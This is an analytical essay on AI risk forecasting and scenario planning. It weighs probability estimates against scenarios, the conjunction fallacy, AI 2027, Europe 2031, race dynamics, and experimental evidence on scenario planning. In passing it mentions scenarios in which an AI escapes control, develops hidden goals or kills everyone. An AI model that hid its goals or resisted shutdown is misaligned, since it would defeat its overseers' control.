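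*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They support forecasts of milestones such as test results and economic effects, if the milestones are meaningful. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in university exams.

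An estimate can also depend on how the analyst handles uncertainty. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a risk of about 1.6 percent that out-of-control AGI will cause a catastrophe, and warns that averages mislead when the inputs are very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe requires three separate events, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. The average risk over the eight possible combinations is 12.5 percent, but in seven of them the risk is about 8 percent or less. A government that minimises expected loss should use the average, but someone who hears "12.5 percent" could easily miss that the risk is probably lower.

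Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to enter the field, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. These are plausible reasons for bias, but they don't show how large the bias is. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify their numbers.

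### Do scenarios avoid the need for probabilities?

A scenario without a probability avoids some of these problems. If a scenario shows that no agency could legally shut down an escaped AI model, officials can fix the gap without deciding whether the chance of an escape is 0.1 or 10 percent. Scenarios can also show what a policy changes, which a single p(doom) estimate cannot. One reader of the 2024 essay noted that there is no clear baseline for AI risk without safety measures, since companies try to make their systems controllable simply to sell them. GO-Science dealt with a similar problem by keeping UK policy fixed in its scenarios.

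Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The first condition is close to a definition of robust policy. The second is much stricter, and few people would apply it to a fire brigade, which is useful only because there is a risk of fire. Even Prepare fails the second condition unless its laboratories and inspectors bring other benefits.

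Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say confidently, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that restrictions are unnecessary or would make extinction more likely. He suggested that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. This is a fair correction, and it makes the test cover high risk as well as low.

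A scenario can't justify an expensive restriction by itself, since anyone who supports a ban is still assuming that the danger is likely enough to be worth the cost. But people may misunderstand a probability even when it is stated. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have reserved the word "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

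Their strongest point is still the one about legitimacy, that a state has to justify limits on freedom to people who can reasonably disagree. In their view, it owes this justification above all to those the limits burden, such as companies that rely on open models. A scenario can provide only part of it. People can examine each step and say which one they doubt, but a reasonable person may understand every step and still think the story too unlikely to justify a ban.

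However, the principle doesn't settle what to do when allowing an activity also imposes a risk. A company that trains a dangerous system puts people at risk without their agreement, and they could demand a justification too. It would therefore be unfair to demand a validated probability of extinction, since neither side can produce one.

### How detail persuades

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In one experiment, they asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave probabilities about three times as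 high, although the first group's question covered a break in relations with or without an invasion. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe even though the added event made it less likely.

Scenario writers add such reasons on purpose, and the effect can be large. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* describes an exercise in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine different futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. The experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, but those for Canada added up to 158 percent on average afterwards. The experts also raised their estimates for events that never happened, so their forecasts became less accurate.

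The exercise did the most harm to the forecasts of open-minded experts working in their own field. In Tetlock's research, such "foxes" usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory. But the foxes took seriously the strange scenarios that hedgehogs dismissed.

Rescaling the probabilities to total 100 percent would not fully correct the error. Suppose an expert initially gives Canada a 20 percent chance of breaking up and an 80 percent chance of staying together. After the exercise, she raises the first figure to 78 percent and leaves the second alone. Rescaling lowers her chance of a break-up to 49 percent, still more than twice her original estimate. A government that wants both scenarios and probabilities should therefore ask for the probabilities first, and ask experts to explain any later change.

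AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is probably the best-known detailed scenario about AI. It follows a fictional American company month by month as its systems take over AI research and the United States races China. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control.

The story's many details make it vivid and also let people check it. In early 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures it could quantify had been very roughly 65 percent as fast as in the story. Most of the other predictions were on schedule. If progress continued at 65 percent of the story's pace, events set at the end of 2027 would happen around the spring of 2029. This is only a rough guide, because the story's pace isn't constant.

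The project deserves credit for the grading, since few scenario writers make claims precise enough to check against a timeline. But the 2025 predictions were mostly about better AI agents and larger investments. Their accuracy is little evidence for or against the later claims, such as that AI systems will develop hidden goals or that governments will fail to stop a race. Readers who see the early chapters come roughly true may trust the last one more than this evidence justifies.

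Europe 2031 has a similar weakness. According to Frederike, its argument depends on several assumptions:

- AI will rival the industrial revolution, and within years.
- There is no cheap way to build a leading model.
- European models are too far behind to rely on.
- The United States and China will ban open models.
- Foreign governments can cut Europe off from the best systems.

If the scenario's five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five held would be about 33 percent. They aren't fully independent, so the real figure might be higher, but a reader absorbed in the story is unlikely to do the calculation.

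A recommendation may not depend on every part of a scenario, though. Better security for European data centres makes sense even if open models remain legal. A vast expansion of computing power to run American models is harder to justify in that case, because Europe could run open models instead. Officials should therefore list the assumptions each measure depends on and ignore the rest of the scenario.

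They could also ask for a second story in which acting on the scenario turns out to be a mistake. For Europe 2031, the losses Frederike fears include wasted billions and suspended democratic norms. A story set in a half-empty data centre in 2031 would make these losses as easy to imagine as European decline.

### Who chooses the futures?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government wrote fifteen national planning scenarios and used them to list the capabilities the country needed for emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues report that twelve of the fifteen concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards those threats. If planners counted the scenarios in which each capability was useful, one that helped only in natural disasters could score at most 3 out of 15, compared with 12 for one that helped only against terrorists.

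The American set had too many scenarios of one kind, but British planners made a different mistake. They anticipated the right kind of danger but relied too heavily on one version of it. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the government's preparations didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

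The invented losses for Wait, Prepare and Restrict show that omitting one scenario can change the decision. With all three futures included, a government that minimises its greatest regret chooses Prepare. Without slow progress, the greatest regrets become 80 for Wait, 25 for Prepare and 15 for Restrict, so the government chooses Restrict. If either of the other futures is omitted instead, it still chooses Prepare. Officials can test any set of scenarios by removing them one at a time, and should examine most closely any scenario whose removal changes the decision.

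Mengesha and colleagues used fixed axes, which limit this bias because critics can object to an axis instead of guessing why a particular story is missing. But the method can't correct bias in the axes themselves, or in the published work the team took its stories from.

A computer could also generate the scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that takes a starting situation and a set of possible events, and finds every distinct outcome that a limited number of those events can produce. Workshops usually produce three to five scenarios, and people favour familiar ones. The program doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, so it doesn't favour familiar ones.

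In one test, the program started from the relations between six countries as of January 2021 and allowed up to five events. The resulting scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that had actually gone to war by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2 percent of the time.

That is better than chance, but chance is a weak baseline, since a well-informed person wouldn't have picked at random. The researchers also wrote the rules after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced which countries and events they included. In a second test, on shipping routes, the program found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Automation makes it harder to leave out an awkward ending, but someone still has to decide which events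 are possible.

### When a scenario changes the future

Like forecasts, scenarios about AI can affect what governments and companies do. Frederike reports that within weeks of Europe 2031 appearing, European elites had moved from discussing how Europe could become self-reliant to discussing how it could get access to the leading models at any cost. This is one person's impression of private meetings. The agreement may also have been shallower than it looked, because after nearly every meeting someone quietly asked Frederike to explain the doubts.

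The most serious worry is that a scenario about a race could cause one. Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to race towards advanced AI or hold back. A country that races loses 20 points whatever the other does. A country that holds back loses nothing if the other also holds back, but loses 60 points if the other races. A country should therefore race if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one third.

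At first, both countries put that chance at 25 percent, so they hold back. Then a widely read scenario describes a race between them in convincing detail, and both raise their estimate to 40 percent. Holding back now has an expected loss of 24 points, so both race and each lose 20 points they could have avoided losing. The scenario has come true, so its writers may seem to have been right all along.

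Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The United States expanded its own missile programme, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The fear of a "missile gap" made restraint politically difficult, though it wasn't the only cause of the build-up.

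Scenarios can also prevent what they describe. If a scenario about stolen model weights persuades companies to improve their security, the theft may never happen. The scenario will then look like a false alarm, even though it worked as intended.

Keeping scenarios secret would be a poor answer to this problem, because officials would lose criticism that might expose a weak assumption, and rivals might imagine something worse. A scenario team could write at least one future in which rivals avoid a race, in the spirit of the conditional questions that Sarma and colleagues recommend, and describe how the rivals verify each other's restraint in as much detail as the other stories describe the competition. In the example, a story that lowered both countries' estimates back below one third would leave each of them 20 points better off.

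### Does scenario planning improve judgement?

Advocates of scenario planning usually point to Shell, but one company's success is weak evidence that the method works. Researchers have run few experiments on it. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments, all with students.

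Schoemaker, a researcher on decision-making, published the first of these studies in 1993. Two of his four experiments tested how scenarios affect the ranges people give for uncertain quantities, and the other two tested whether people's beliefs were consistent with one another. His business students gave wider ranges for figures such as a company's profit margin after using scenarios. People are often too sure of themselves, and Schoemaker concluded that scenarios offset this bias with another, the conjunction fallacy, which makes people take more futures seriously.

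This explanation also fits Tetlock's results. Scenarios may help overconfident people by widening the range of futures they consider, but may lead open-minded experts, who already consider many, to believe in too many. Neither researcher tested this directly.

In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite effect on confidence. They asked psychology students for forecasts fifty years ahead, such as the murder rate in Chicago. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that read none. Schoemaker's study had no control group, and his students knew more about their subject, so either difference might explain the conflicting results. In the third experiment, from 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios made students less sensitive to how a choice was worded. The students also rated their own decisions as better, which is weak evidence that the decisions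 were better.

Phadnis and colleagues tested experienced people on real decisions in three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which had to choose investments in roads, ports and railways for the next thirty years. The participants included company heads, transport executives and government planners. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups.

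Each expert first said which investments the agency should make and how confident they were in their answers. The groups then discussed their scenarios and voted with poker chips, dividing 100 points among the investments and vetoing between one and three as wasteful. The experts answered the same questions again, heard from the other groups, and then answered a final time.

Using several scenarios barely changed the experts' overall confidence. In the first workshop, they changed 189 of 343 judgements (55 percent), but the distribution of their confidence stayed almost the same. In the second, they changed 198 of 285, and their average confidence rose from 81.1 to 81.4 percent.

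A single scenario did affect the direction of the experts' judgements. When experts in the second workshop changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63 percent of the time if their group had found it useful, and less favourable 69 percent of the time if their group had found it wasteful. They were much less likely to change judgements they had been certain about. These shifts give some support to the complaint that whoever picks the scenarios steers the result, and are a reason never to give officials just one. But the experts' own votes had decided which investments counted as useful, so part of the pattern may only reflect the experts' agreement with their own votes.

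The most relevant result for policy came from the third workshop, where 27 experts chose a strategy for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money and deciding later. The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65 percent of the time before the exercise and 50 percent of the time afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 percent.

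This is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to keep their options open, but the workshops had no control group. Experts who spent a day discussing transport without scenarios might have changed their minds just as much. The 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 people, so they are much weaker evidence than 351 independent opinions. And a flexible strategy isn't always better, as the long lead times of the Dutch sea defences show.

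Later writing hasn't resolved the matter. The workshop researchers said in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that the few existing experiments had led to conflicting conclusions. In 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote that the evidence on whether scenario planning counters bias was still mixed.

The strongest experiment compared forecasts with actual outcomes. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The first year included about 1,600 forecasters, not counting those who traded in prediction markets. The training took about 45 minutes. The scenario version taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, and to avoid incoherent scenarios, overestimating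 change, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent.

Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate over the year than those with no training, and those with probability training were more accurate still, but the gains were modest. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Among people working alone, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

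The result suggests that people can learn to use scenarios without making the mistake Tetlock found, since the forecasters' training included a warning about it. But the questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and covered events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office, which are much easier to define and check than transformative AI. The forecasters also used their training to predict events rather than to choose policies.

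None of these studies shows whether governments make better policy with scenarios. The freight experts weren't accountable for their advice, while a minister has to defend a decision to voters and other departments. The experts also judged investments that an agency had already proposed, so the workshops couldn't show whether scenarios help people invent better options. Nobody measured how long the effects lasted. The RAND games on AI had no comparison group.

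A government could test some of this fairly cheaply. It could have teams of officials plan for the same AI emergency, randomly giving some teams scenarios and others an ordinary briefing of the same length. Independent experts would then write several new futures, including a few in which no emergency occurs, and judge how each plan would perform in them without knowing which team wrote it. The trial could show whether officials with scenarios prepare for more dangers than their colleagues and how much more they spend on dangers that never occur, but not whether a plan would work in 2035.
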